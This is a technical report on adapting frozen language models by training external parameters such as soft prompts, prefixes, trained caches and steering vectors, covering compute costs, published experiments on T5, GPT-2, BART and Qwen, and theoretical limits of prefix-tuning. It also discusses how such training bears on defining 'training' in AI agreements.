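# Trained parameters outside a model's weights: soft prompts, trained caches, steering vectors and memory modules

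## How a model can be trained without changing its weights

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Its output depends on its parameters, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define as the numbers that training sets and the network then uses in its computation. They divide parameters into weights, which the network multiplies by other numbers, and biases, which it adds. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. Ordinary training adjusts these parameters, first on trillions of tokens (pretraining) and later on smaller, more selective datasets (post-training).

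Researchers can also adapt such a model by leaving all its original weights unchanged and training a separate set of numbers, which they feed into the network's computation while it runs. The pretrained network is called the base model, and it is frozen if none of its weights change. The separate numbers are called external parameters. There can be very few of them. Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, describe guiding an 11-billion-parameter model with about 20,000 trained numbers.

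### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one in a table that is part of the weights. This vector is the token's embedding. Each position in the text then carries a vector of fixed width through the layers, called the hidden state or residual stream. Jurafsky and Martin describe a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, each of which takes the hidden state as input and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

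Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. The layer multiplies the hidden state at each position by three weight matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares that position's query with the keys of all positions up to i, and takes a weighted average of their values:

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ) and j ≤ i

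Here dₖ is the number of entries in each key vector. In a sentence about a chicken crossing a road, if the word at position i is "it", the weights αᵢⱼ will tend to be large for "chicken" and "road". A real layer runs several of these computations in parallel and combines the results with another matrix. The second addition comes from a feedforward network, which processes each position separately: FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. The W's are weights, the b's are biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

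The keys and values of text already processed never change, because no position draws on later ones. Software therefore stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again for each new token. This cache gets large, and *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 84 GB for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model working over 128,000 tokens.

The attention formula gives the same result for the same keys and values, whether they were computed from text or loaded from a file. The same is true of the hidden state that enters a layer. Numbers that are not weights therefore enter the computation at several points, and they don't have to come from text.

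### Passing the loss back through frozen layers

Training requires a measure of error. For language models this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent computes a gradient for every trainable number, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that number increased slightly, and moves the number a small step in the opposite direction. A forward pass computes the prediction and the loss, and then a backward pass computes the gradients by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back through the layers.

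At each weight matrix the chain rule calls for two products. Suppose a layer turns an input x into y = xW, and the backward pass has already found ∂loss/∂y. Then:

∂loss/∂W = xᵀ (∂loss/∂y)

∂loss/∂x = (∂loss/∂y) Wᵀ

The first product is the weight gradient, which gives the change to make to W. The second is the activation gradient, which ordinary training does not use to update x. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, explains that the layer below needs this gradient to start its own calculation. Freezing the layer means skipping the first product but still computing the second, which uses the values in W without changing them.

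For example, a network might have two frozen weights, 2 and 3, and one trainable input z, so that its output is 3 × 2 × z. If z starts at 1, the output is 6. With a target of 12 and a loss of half the squared error, the loss is 18. The gradient at the output is −6. Backpropagation multiplies it by 3 to give −18, then by 2 to give −36, which is the gradient for z. With a step size of 0.01, z moves to 1.36, the output to 8.16 and the loss to about 7.4. Repeating the step brings z close to 2 and the loss close to zero, while the weights stay at 2 and 3. If the first weight were 0, the gradient for z would also be zero and no value of z would help, because external parameters can act only through what the frozen weights already compute.

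Lester and Constant use the same procedure on a full-size model: they compute the loss, propagate it back through the whole model, and update only the new vectors. Ordinary prompting also leaves the weights unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the activations (the intermediate values that the network computes), and they distinguish this "in-context learning" from learning by gradient descent. Training external parameters leaves the weights fixed, as prompting does, but uses gradient descent over a dataset to find the parameters' values. According to Lester and Constant, limits on input length typically keep a text prompt under 50 examples, while a trained prompt can condense thousands or millions.

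### Four places for the trained values

In a real model, the z of the toy case can sit in any of four places.

- It can sit before the input. A soft prompt, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, learned by backpropagation, is a run of trained vectors ahead of the embedded text, and the vectors need not match any real word.
- It can sit in the key-value cache, as trained keys and values where those of earlier text would be. These make up a prefix, or a trained cache if their purpose is to stand in for a body of text.
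- It can sit at a layer's output, where the network adds a constant vector, the steering vector, to the result.
- It can sit in an attached retriever or memory: a separate model that selects text to put before the base model, or a trained store that the base model consults while it runs.

These sets of parameters differ a good deal in size. In a model with 32 layers and a hidden state 4,096 numbers wide, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920 numbers. A trained cache of the same length needs a key and a value at every layer, so it has 2 × 32 × 20 × 4,096, or about 5.2 million numbers, though it has fewer in the many models whose attention heads share keys and values. A steering vector at one layer has 4,096. A retriever or memory has no inherent size limit, since it can itself be a neural network.

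The distinction between external parameters and the model's own can also be slight. A steering vector v added right after the feedforward network has exactly the same effect as the bias b₂. In a model that has such a bias, replacing b₂ with b₂ + v would produce identical behaviour but change the model's own parameters. LoRA, the most common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, differs from all four methods because it trains a small low-rank correction to the weight matrices themselves, so the model uses W + γBA in place of W.

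### What the training costs

Freezing the weights saves only part of the training computation. For a base model with N weights, the forward pass takes 2N floating-point operations (FLOP) per token of training data, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation because it needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for code, explains. Each set of gradients requires a matrix product of the same size as the forward one, which adds 2N, so the total is about 6N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this estimate, and *Truncate or Not?*, a scaling study from October 2026, still treats 2N forward and 4N backward as the usual convention.

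When the base model is frozen, training doesn't require gradients for its weights. The backward pass still has to compute activation gradients, but it can stop at the lowest point in the model that has a trainable value.

| What is trained | Forward | Activation gradients | Weight gradients | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2N | 2N | 2N | 6N |
| Values at the input, base model frozen | 2N | 2N | 0 | 4N |
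| Values halfway up the layers, base model frozen | 2N | N | 0 | 3N |
| Values at the last layer, base model frozen | 2N | near 0 | 0 | just over 2N |

A trained cache has values in every layer, including the first, so training it takes about 4N FLOP per token. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 10 million tokens, full training takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and training at the input takes 3.2 × 10¹⁷. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives nearly the same ratio for LoRA, which takes slightly more than two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning because of the extra work on the small added matrices. The table excludes compute for the external parameters themselves, which is negligible for a vector but may not be for a large memory module.

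The estimate also ignores the part of attention that compares queries with keys and averages the values. The compute for this part grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model calculates that it equals the compute for all the weight-related work once the text has eight times as many tokens as the hidden state has dimensions, or roughly 64,000 tokens for a large model. This part of attention multiplies activations by other activations, so there is no weight gradient to skip and freezing the weights saves no compute there. At that length, training with frozen weights takes about five sixths of the compute of full training, which matters for methods that train on long documents.

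The large saving is in memory. Full fine-tuning must store a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for every weight, often at higher precision than the weights, and Thinking Machines estimate that it usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the same model. They find that LoRA needs a setup only slightly larger than the one for running the model. The same reasoning applies to a soft prompt or a steering vector, which has even fewer trainable numbers, although training still requires keeping or recomputing the forward pass's activations for the backward pass.

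### Elicitation and new knowledge

How much a few thousand trained parameters can do for a model with billions depends on whether the model already has the ability. Elicitation brings out something the base model can already do but does not readily show, while teaching supplies knowledge or skill that it lacked. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue that this distinction matters for safety. People with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent ability, they argue, whereas teaching a new one faces a higher and more predictable barrier. Test scores alone do not distinguish the two, because both kinds of training can start from the same poor score and end at the same good one.

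The proposed measure, excess description length, counts how much usable information training extracts from the data. The model's loss on each example is recorded before the model trains on it, and equals the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. The excess description length is the sum of these losses over n examples, minus n times the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. For example, two models might both start at 1 bit per yes-or-no question and finish at 0.1. If the first drops to 0.1 after a single example, its excess is 0.9 bits. If the second declines steadily over 100 examples, its excess is about 45 bits, which means it had to absorb fifty times as much information to reach the same loss.

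Experiments on real models fit this picture. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure across several model families and sizes, finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example are enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A soft prompt or a steering vector is well within that range of sizes. Some of the reported gain may come only from learning the expected answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat as separate from acquiring a capability. People have sometimes drawn latent abilities out of models long after release, as Hofstätter,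 Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game*.

The number of trained parameters should matter more when a model has to learn new knowledge. Thinking Machines cite earlier work showing that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. If the same is true of parameters outside the weights, which is a guess, 20,000 parameters could store about 5 kilobytes, and the cache of 5.2 million parameters about 1.3 megabytes. Reinforcement learning, where the model gets a reward for correct answers, may need little capacity. Thinking Machines estimate that common policy-gradient methods provide about one bit of information per attempt, so training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each would provide at most 320,000 bits.

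### What counts as training

An agreement that limits AI training, as a draft international agreement on superintelligence would, has to define training, or developers and inspectors will each apply their own definition. Defining it as a change to the model's weights would miss some training. A developer could run gradient descent on external parameters for weeks, using two thirds of the usual compute per token, and an inspector who compared the weight files from before and after would find them identical. The definition still has some appeal, because it looks easy to check and matches ordinary usage. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook describes training as setting the network's weights and contrasts it with inference, the running of the finished model. But the textbook's account of fine-tuning is broader and includes the case where only the parameters of "specific extra circuitry" change.

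## Soft prompts and prefixes: the T5 and GPT-2 experiments

In 2021 two research groups showed that training a small set of added values could adapt a frozen language model to a task. Lester and colleagues at Google put a soft prompt in front of the input of T5, the company's family of models in five sizes. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, put trained keys and values into every attention layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 and of BART, which they used for summarising news. These models are small and old by today's standards, but later work still builds on both designs. The two papers disagreed on whether training at the input alone is enough.

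### Prompt tuning on T5

T5 treats every task as writing text, so to classify a sentence it writes the name of the class. The embeddings of an n-token input form a matrix X with n rows and d columns, where d is the width of the hidden state. Prompt tuning stacks a second matrix P, with p rows and d columns, on top of X, and the network processes all p + n rows in the same way. Training looks for the P that minimises the usual cross-entropy loss over the training examples (X, Y), while the weights θ stay fixed:

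loss(P) = −Σ log Prθ(Y | [P; X])

The largest T5 model, XXL, has 11 billion weights and a width of 4,096, so a prompt of five vectors has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 values. At 32 bits each, these take up about 80 kilobytes, while one copy of the model takes up 42 gigabytes. The main experiments used prompts of 100 vectors, which for XXL is 409,600 values, or 0.004% of the model. Training a 100-vector prompt on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, took just under four hours on 16 of Google's TPU v3 chips, while a one-vector prompt took 21 minutes.

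Lester and colleagues used a modified version of the T5 that Google had released. T5's pretraining deletes short stretches of text and has the model fill the gaps, with special marker tokens in both the input and the answer, so the model never learns to continue ordinary text. They suspected that a prompt alone could not override this training. Before freezing the model, they therefore trained all its weights for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text, a tenth as many steps as the original pretraining. Without this stage, only two of the five sizes worked well, and the middle sizes often never learned to write a valid label. XXL gave strong results either way. The method therefore did depend on a change to the weights for the smaller models, though they made that change only once and used the result for every task.

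The main test was SuperGLUE, a set of eight English language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning fell short of full fine-tuning on the smaller models but caught up as the models grew. At 11 billion parameters, it matched even a T5 fine-tuned on all eight tasks together, and single prompts averaged a score of 90.5. That score is probably slightly high, because it comes from the same development data used to decide when to stop training.

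Lester and colleagues also compared their prompts with GPT-3, which received its instructions and a few examples as text. With a trained prompt, T5 Large (783 million parameters) beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and T5 Small matched a GPT-3 model 16 times its size. The comparison favours T5, since its prompts were trained on full training sets, which ranged from about 250 examples to 100,000. The results are therefore better evidence for gradient descent on a full dataset than for soft prompts in particular.

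Prompt length mattered less in bigger models. Most models needed more than one vector to do well but gained little beyond 20, and the larger ones got slightly worse beyond 100. XXL did well with a single vector. The vectors' starting values also mattered less as model size increased. Smaller models did best when the vectors started as the embeddings of the answer labels, worse when they started as those of common words, and worst when they started as random numbers, but at XXL these differences disappeared. The paper's interpretation is that a larger model needs less of a signal to produce a given behaviour, as one would expect if the prompt elicits an ability the model already has.

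The trained vectors' nearest neighbours in the vocabulary tended to form groups of related words, often including the answer labels, though the sequence of neighbours didn't read as an instruction. Prompts for BoolQ had neighbours such as "science" and "engineering", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science.

Freezing the model might also help on unfamiliar data, because a small prompt has less room to memorise quirks of the training set. To test this, the researchers trained on questions about Wikipedia passages and evaluated on six other question sets. On questions from school textbooks, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning 54.3 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. On the other five sets, prompt tuning led by 0.4 to 1.2 points on three and trailed by 1.2 and 1.8 on two. The researchers also trained models to spot duplicate questions on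 the website Quora and tested them on paraphrases from news articles, where prompt tuning reached 76.3% accuracy and fine-tuning 73.1%. When they trained on the news paraphrases and tested on the Quora questions, the two methods were about even. Prompt tuning seems to transfer at least as well as fine-tuning, but only the textbook result suggests a large advantage.

### Prefix-tuning on GPT-2 and BART

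A soft prompt enters at the bottom of the network, and the frozen layers compute its keys and values at every level above. Any effect it has on layer 20 must pass through the 19 layers below. Li and Liang removed this restriction by training the keys and values of every layer directly. If hᵢ stands for all the keys and values at position i, across all layers, then:

hᵢ = P[i, :] if position i is in the prefix, and hᵢ = LM(zᵢ, h₍<ᵢ₎) otherwise

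Here zᵢ is the token at position i and LM is the frozen model. Later tokens attend to the prefix as they would to earlier text. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and in each layer a position's key and value contain 1,024 numbers each, so each prefix position takes 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. A prefix of five positions takes 245,760, a little under 0.1% of the model's parameter count.

Their ablation compared the full prefix with training input embeddings only. The task, E2E, was to write a sentence describing a restaurant from a table of its attributes, and outputs were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written descriptions from 0 to 100. The full prefix scored 69.7. Training only the input embeddings scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty. The embedding-only versions also trained far fewer values (20,480 for twenty vectors), so the test does not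 fully separate the effect of depth from the effect of size. But doubling the length from ten to twenty vectors brought no gain, which suggests that adding more vectors at the input would not have matched the full prefix's score.

Training only input vectors was enough for T5 but not for GPT-2 Medium. Model size probably explains much of the difference, since GPT-2 Medium has 345 million parameters and Lester and colleagues also found input-only training weak in models that small. The tasks differed too, and it is harder to prompt a model to write an accurate sentence than to choose between labels. Neither paper includes the other's tasks, so the effects of model size and task are hard to separate.

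Training the prefix directly turned out to be unstable. The outcome was very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values, and performance dropped slightly. Li and Liang therefore trained a narrower matrix P′, 512 columns wide for the table tasks, together with a feedforward network that expands each of its rows to full width:

P[i, :] = MLP(P′[i, :])

At the end of training they computed P once, saved it, and threw away P′ and the network. With this reparameterisation, developers can train many more values than they keep. In *PEFT-Bench*, a comparison of adaptation methods on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) trained 34.2 million values to obtain a prefix of 32 positions. The model has 32 layers, each with keys and values 1,024 wide, so the finished prefix has only 32 × 32 × 2 × 1,024 values, or about 2.1 million. The number of "trained parameters"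 under a rule would therefore depend on whether the rule covers the training run or the saved file.

Li and Liang report that one pass through 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with prefix-tuning and 0.3 hours with full fine-tuning. These times are consistent with the estimate that training against a frozen model takes about two thirds of the usual compute, but they are too rounded to confirm it precisely.

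| Task | Model | Measure | Full fine-tuning | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E: restaurant descriptions | GPT-2 Medium | BLEU | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| DART: descriptions of open-domain tables | GPT-2 Medium | BLEU | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| WebNLG: topics seen in training | GPT-2 Medium | BLEU | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| WebNLG: new topics | GPT-2 Medium | BLEU | 27.7 | 45.6 |
| XSUM: news summaries | BART Large | ROUGE-L | 37.25 | 36.05 |

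On the table tasks, prefix-tuning and fine-tuning did about equally well on familiar topics, and prefix-tuning did much better on new ones. Some of that advantage came from an unusually poor fine-tuned model. With the larger GPT-2, the gap on new topics was smaller, with prefix-tuning scoring 47.7 and fine-tuning 43.1. Prefix-tuning also led by 2.9 BLEU on average with only 50 to 500 training examples, and this lead shrank as the data grew.

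On summarisation, by contrast, prefix-tuning scored below full fine-tuning. The prefix in the table has about 2% as many values as BART, and one with 0.1% scored lower still, at 35.05. Li and Liang point out that XSUM has four times as many examples as the table-to-text datasets and inputs 17 times as long, and that summarising also requires working out which points matter. The best prefix length was about 10 positions for table-to-text and 200 for summarisation. These 2021 results already suggested that the method did best with little data and a task close to the model's existing abilities, and fell behind when there was more to learn.

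### Comparisons on current models

Practitioners mostly chose LoRA instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a technical guide from June 2026, lists LoRA as "Standard" and both prompt and prefix tuning as "Niche". *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), which proposes a redesigned prefix, reports that use of the original design has declined sharply. Practitioners prefer LoRA partly because they can merge a finished LoRA into the weights, after which the model runs at its original speed, while a prefix takes up part of the context. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) adds that prompts and prefixes do not directly adapt the feedforward layers, where many researchers think models store facts.

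Belanec and colleagues tested seven methods on 27 datasets covering language understanding, mathematics and code. LoRA averaged 80.1, prompt tuning 50.0 and prefix tuning 45.9. There are good reasons to blame the training setup for the two low scores, which would otherwise nearly rule out soft prompts for current models.

The simple average of the reported scores is about 57 for the untrained model and about 50 for prompt tuning. Training made the model worse, so something went wrong in the optimisation. The number of trained values wasn't the problem, since BitFit, which trains only bias terms, scored 75.3 with 163,840 values, while the soft prompt had 409,600. The benchmark used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method. Lester and colleagues had settled on 0.3 for T5 after a search, which is 6,000 times higher, though they used a different optimiser. Belanec and colleagues say that soft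 prompts would probably need tuning for each dataset. Their results show that soft prompts are hard to train with default settings, which is a drawback for users, but don't measure the best a soft prompt can do. The benchmark also has no full fine-tuning baseline.

Other recent comparisons are more favorable to the frozen-model methods. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on English data and tested them in other languages. Prefix tuning consistently beat a LoRA with a similar number of trained values, by up to 4 to 6%, with as few as 1.23 million values. Both 2021 papers reported the same kind of advantage on unfamiliar data. However, matching the sizes meant using a small LoRA, and a larger one might have done better.

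The closest match between a soft prompt and LoRA comes from work on images. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon and Apple, adapted Qwen3-VL-8B, an open image-and-text model, to find objects in 20 specialised image collections, using ten labelled examples from each. Detection accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 10.8 to 14.2 with a soft prompt of one to three vectors, or 7,168 values on average. The best of six LoRA sizes, with 174.6 million values, also reached 14.2.

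The averages were equal, but scores differed widely by subject. LoRA scored 20.2 on aerial images and the soft prompt 9.0, while the soft prompt did better on sports scenes, by 13.8 to 9.6. Each score comes from a single run, and repeating the runs with other random seeds changed the scores by 20 to 28%. On medical images, every version of the general model scored 1 or below, whereas a specialised detector fine-tuned on the same images reached 35.3. The paper suggests that the general model lacked the necessary knowledge, so neither a prompt nor a small amount of fine-tuning could bring it out.

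The same experiments tested how much adaptation damages a model's other abilities. With the best-scoring LoRA attached, Qwen3-VL lost 35% of its accuracy at answering questions about images. The soft prompt caused no loss because it is left out when the model does other work. The comparison is uneven, since a developer can also detach a LoRA that has not been merged into the weights.

### Soft prompts trained by reinforcement learning

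In all these experiments, the training data contained the right answers. Reasoning models now get much of their post-training from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) used this method to train soft prompts for three frozen Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems.

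Xu and colleagues trained a pool of prompts, each starting from the embeddings of a written instruction, such as one to split the problem into cases. For each problem, the model made several attempts with each of two prompts. The prompts tended to converge on the same behaviour, so the team added a second reward that rises when a small classifier correctly predicts which prompt produced a given answer. The table shows average accuracy over four attempts, in per cent.

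| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Soft prompts | Soft prompts with second reward | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 53.4 | 66.9 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 59.7 | 72.0 | 76.1 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 30.0 | 43.5 | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 55.4 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 33.7 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 65.3 |

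On the two smaller models, the better version of the soft prompts achieved 61% to 69% of the improvement from training all the weights. The gain came from the training rather than the wording, since the 4-billion-parameter model scored 27.5 on MATH-500 with the original instructions, slightly below its score with none. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the soft prompts achieved only 41% of the full improvement on GSM8K and 23% on MATH-500. In the T5 experiments, the gap between soft prompts and full training had closed as models grew. Three models are too few to establish the opposite trend, but they give no reason to assume that the gap also closes in reinforcement learning.

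When one success in four attempts was enough, however, the soft prompts matched full training on MATH-500 with the 4-billion-parameter model, at 69.2% each, and beat it on GSM8K, by 94.5% to 91.8%. Two prompts that push the model towards different methods make its attempts more varied, which could help someone who can easily check the answers.

Xu and colleagues say training took a third to a sixth of the GPU-hours needed to train all the weights. Skipping the weight gradients would save only about a third of the computation in the training passes and none in generating attempts. The rest of the saving presumably comes from the lower memory needs, which let the whole experiment run on a single 96-gigabyte GPU.

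*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. None were soft prompts or prefixes, but some train similarly few values. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 40.5%, full training 44.9% and LoRA 42.5%. DoRA, a LoRA variant that splits each adapted weight matrix into a size and a direction and trains the two separately, did best at 46.6%. VeRA, which trains only scaling vectors amounting to 0.003% of the parameters, averaged 40.7%.

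Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of trainable values, which fits poorly with the estimate that it supplies only about one bit of information per attempt. They also used the same settings for every method. IA³, which rescales activations with trained vectors, fell to 22.3%, far below the untrained model, though it had averaged 74.7 in PEFT-Bench, well ahead of the soft prompts. This suggests that the settings were partly at fault, and that low scores at this scale may reflect poor training as much as too little capacity.

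### Running a model with a soft prompt

Inference software normally takes token numbers as input and looks up the vectors itself. The Hugging Face Transformers library, which many researchers use, also lets a programmer pass in vectors directly. Where that option is missing, a programmer can add the trained vectors to the embedding table as extra rows, as *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* does. Each vector then has its own token number, and the software handles the soft prompt like any other tokens. A customer of a service that accepts only text could not use a soft prompt without the operator's help.

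A server can also run many soft prompts at once because they all use the same model. Lester and colleagues describe batching examples from different tasks, each with its own prompt, and Li and Liang propose doing the same with a personal prefix for each user. If the operator processes the prompt afresh for each query, 100 extra vectors in an 8-billion-parameter model add about 100 × 2 × 8 billion = 1.6 trillion FLOP per query. Belanec and colleagues put the base model's own computation in their tests at roughly 5 trillion. However, in a model that processes text from left to right, a prompt at the start gives the same keys and values every time, so the operator can compute them once and store them, which turns the soft prompt into a prefix.

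Like a steering vector folded into a bias, the extra rows make it harder to distinguish external parameters from weights. The embedding table is part of the model's weights, so adding a trained vector to it changes the weight file, even though every original number stays the same. If the developer instead stores the same 4,096 values in a separate file and loads them at run time, the model's outputs are identical and the weight file is unchanged.

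## What a trained prefix can and cannot make a frozen model do

Soft prompts came close to full training in some of the T5 and Qwen experiments and fell well short in others. Poor optimisation explains part of the difference, but a prefix is also limited mathematically, because it affects the text that follows only through attention, which averages the prefix's values with those of the text. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) analysed this limit for a single layer in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and concluded that a prefix can elicit skills a model already has but cannot teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. Their later work weakened that conclusion.

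### One attention layer with a prefix

Let sᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ) be the score of text token j at position i before the softmax divides by the total, Tᵢ the sum of these scores over the text, and Pᵢ the sum of the corresponding scores over the prefix. Without a prefix, the attention weight is αᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ / Tᵢ. A prefix leaves the numerator alone and adds Pᵢ to the denominator. If λᵢ = Pᵢ / (Tᵢ + Pᵢ) is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, then:

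α′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ / (Tᵢ + Pᵢ) = (1 − λᵢ) αᵢⱼ

Every text token's weight shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. The layer's output becomes a mix of the original output aᵢ and a weighted average pᵢ of the prefix's values:

a′ᵢ = (1 − λᵢ) aᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ

For example, suppose two text tokens have scores 6 and 2 and values (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is (3, 1). If we add a one-position prefix with score 8 and value (−1, 5), it takes half the attention, and the text tokens' weights fall to 0.375 and 0.125. The output becomes half of (3, 1) plus half of (−1, 5), which is (1, 3). The prefix has changed the output a great deal, but the ratio between the text tokens' weights is still 3 to 1.

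A prefix can fail when it has to change the outputs of two texts in different ways. Suppose a second text ends in the same word as the first, so its query is the same, but its original output is (1, 3), and the task is to swap the two numbers in both outputs. The new output always lies on the line between the original output and p. To move the first text's output from (3, 1) to (1, 3), p must lie beyond (1, 3), so its first number must be below 1. To move the second text's output from (1, 3) to (3, 1), p's first number must be above 3. But p depends only on the query and the prefix, so it is the same for both texts, and no prefix of any length can make both swaps. Training the layer's value weights could, by exchanging the two coordinates.

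A one-position prefix always pulls the output towards the same vector. A longer prefix can pull it in different directions for different queries, because with n positions p can be any weighted average of n values. Petrov and colleagues found that this average varied little in real trained prefixes, because attention was spread over the prefix positions in almost the same way whatever the input. They suspect that two roles conflict, since in their version of the method one trained vector has to supply both the key that attracts attention and the value that sets the direction.

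### Sorting and counting with small transformers

Petrov and colleagues tested the argument on small transformers they trained from scratch. A model with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order and got 91% of its answers fully correct. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while training a one-position prefix instead gave 0%. The attention head attended first to the smallest digits, and a prefix could not make it attend first to the largest.

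Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skills a task required. The team trained another one-layer model on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, so the model got each right about a quarter of the time. With a prefix trained for one task, accuracy on that task rose to between 90% and 98%. A ten-position prefix also got a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks to sort in ascending order and then add one, a combination it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. On a task that required counting how often each digit appeared, a prefix of the same length reached 1%.

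In a four-layer model, a LoRA on the feedforward layers learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a 12-position prefix with the same number of trained values scored 0%. This is good evidence that where the trained values act matters, as well as how many there are. However, the comparison covers only one task on a tiny model. Prefixes are also hard to train, so the 0% score doesn't prove that no suitable prefix exists.

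Stacking layers loosens the limit, because the prefix shifts the first layer's outputs and the second layer computes its queries and keys from them. Relative attention among the text tokens can therefore change from the second layer on. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. The second layer's score for a pair of tokens gains one term that depends on the first token and another that depends on the second, but the term for how the two tokens interact can only be scaled down, whereas full fine-tuning can change it freely. In a real model, feedforward layers and dozens of further attention layers add to these effects. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports that prefixes changed the attention patterns of full-size language models considerably, even though the models performed badly with them. The exact limit therefore applies only to the first layer of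 a real model, where Petrov and colleagues confirmed it on Meta's LLaMA.

The limit also applies to soft prompts in models that read from left to right, because an operator can store a soft prompt in such a model as a prefix. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that the two are equivalent as long as the text keeps the same position numbers. The proof fails for encoders of two or more layers in which every position attends to every other, because the prompt's deeper keys and values then depend on the text. T5 has such an encoder and GPT-2 does not, which may be another reason, besides model size, why training at the input alone was enough for T5 but not for GPT-2 Medium.

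### Two examples that no prompt can fit

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved one theorem about the power of soft prompts and another about their limits. The first shows that there is a transformer that, given the right prompt, can approximate any function in a very broad class to a chosen accuracy. These are the functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input.

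The proof builds the transformer by hand. It rounds all inputs and outputs to points on a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. It then numbers these functions and constructs a network that contains them all, with the prompt serving as the number of the function to run. Even if each input and output is just two numbers, each rounded to one of ten levels, there are 100 possible inputs and 100¹⁰⁰ functions. The prompt only selects a function that is already in the weights, and greater accuracy requires a bigger network.

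The second theorem generalizes the swapping problem above. Given a one-layer transformer, Wang and colleagues construct two short inputs that end in the same token, x₀, and require a different output at that token for each. The shared token produces the same query in both inputs, so the prompt's contribution p points the same way in both. They choose the examples so that the two required outputs need p to lie in regions that do not overlap. On three such datasets, the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length. Training either the feedforward weights or a rank-2 LoRA brought the error almost to zero.

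The theorem's assumptions include that the attention matrices have full rank and that the feedforward network doesn't map too wide a range of different inputs to the same output, since it could then compensate for attention's errors. The second condition holds if the product of the two feedforward matrices' norms (the most that each can stretch a vector) is below 1. Wang and colleagues call this bound mild. It looks demanding for a large modern network, but the theorem needs only a weaker condition, which is easier to satisfy when the hidden state has thousands of dimensions.

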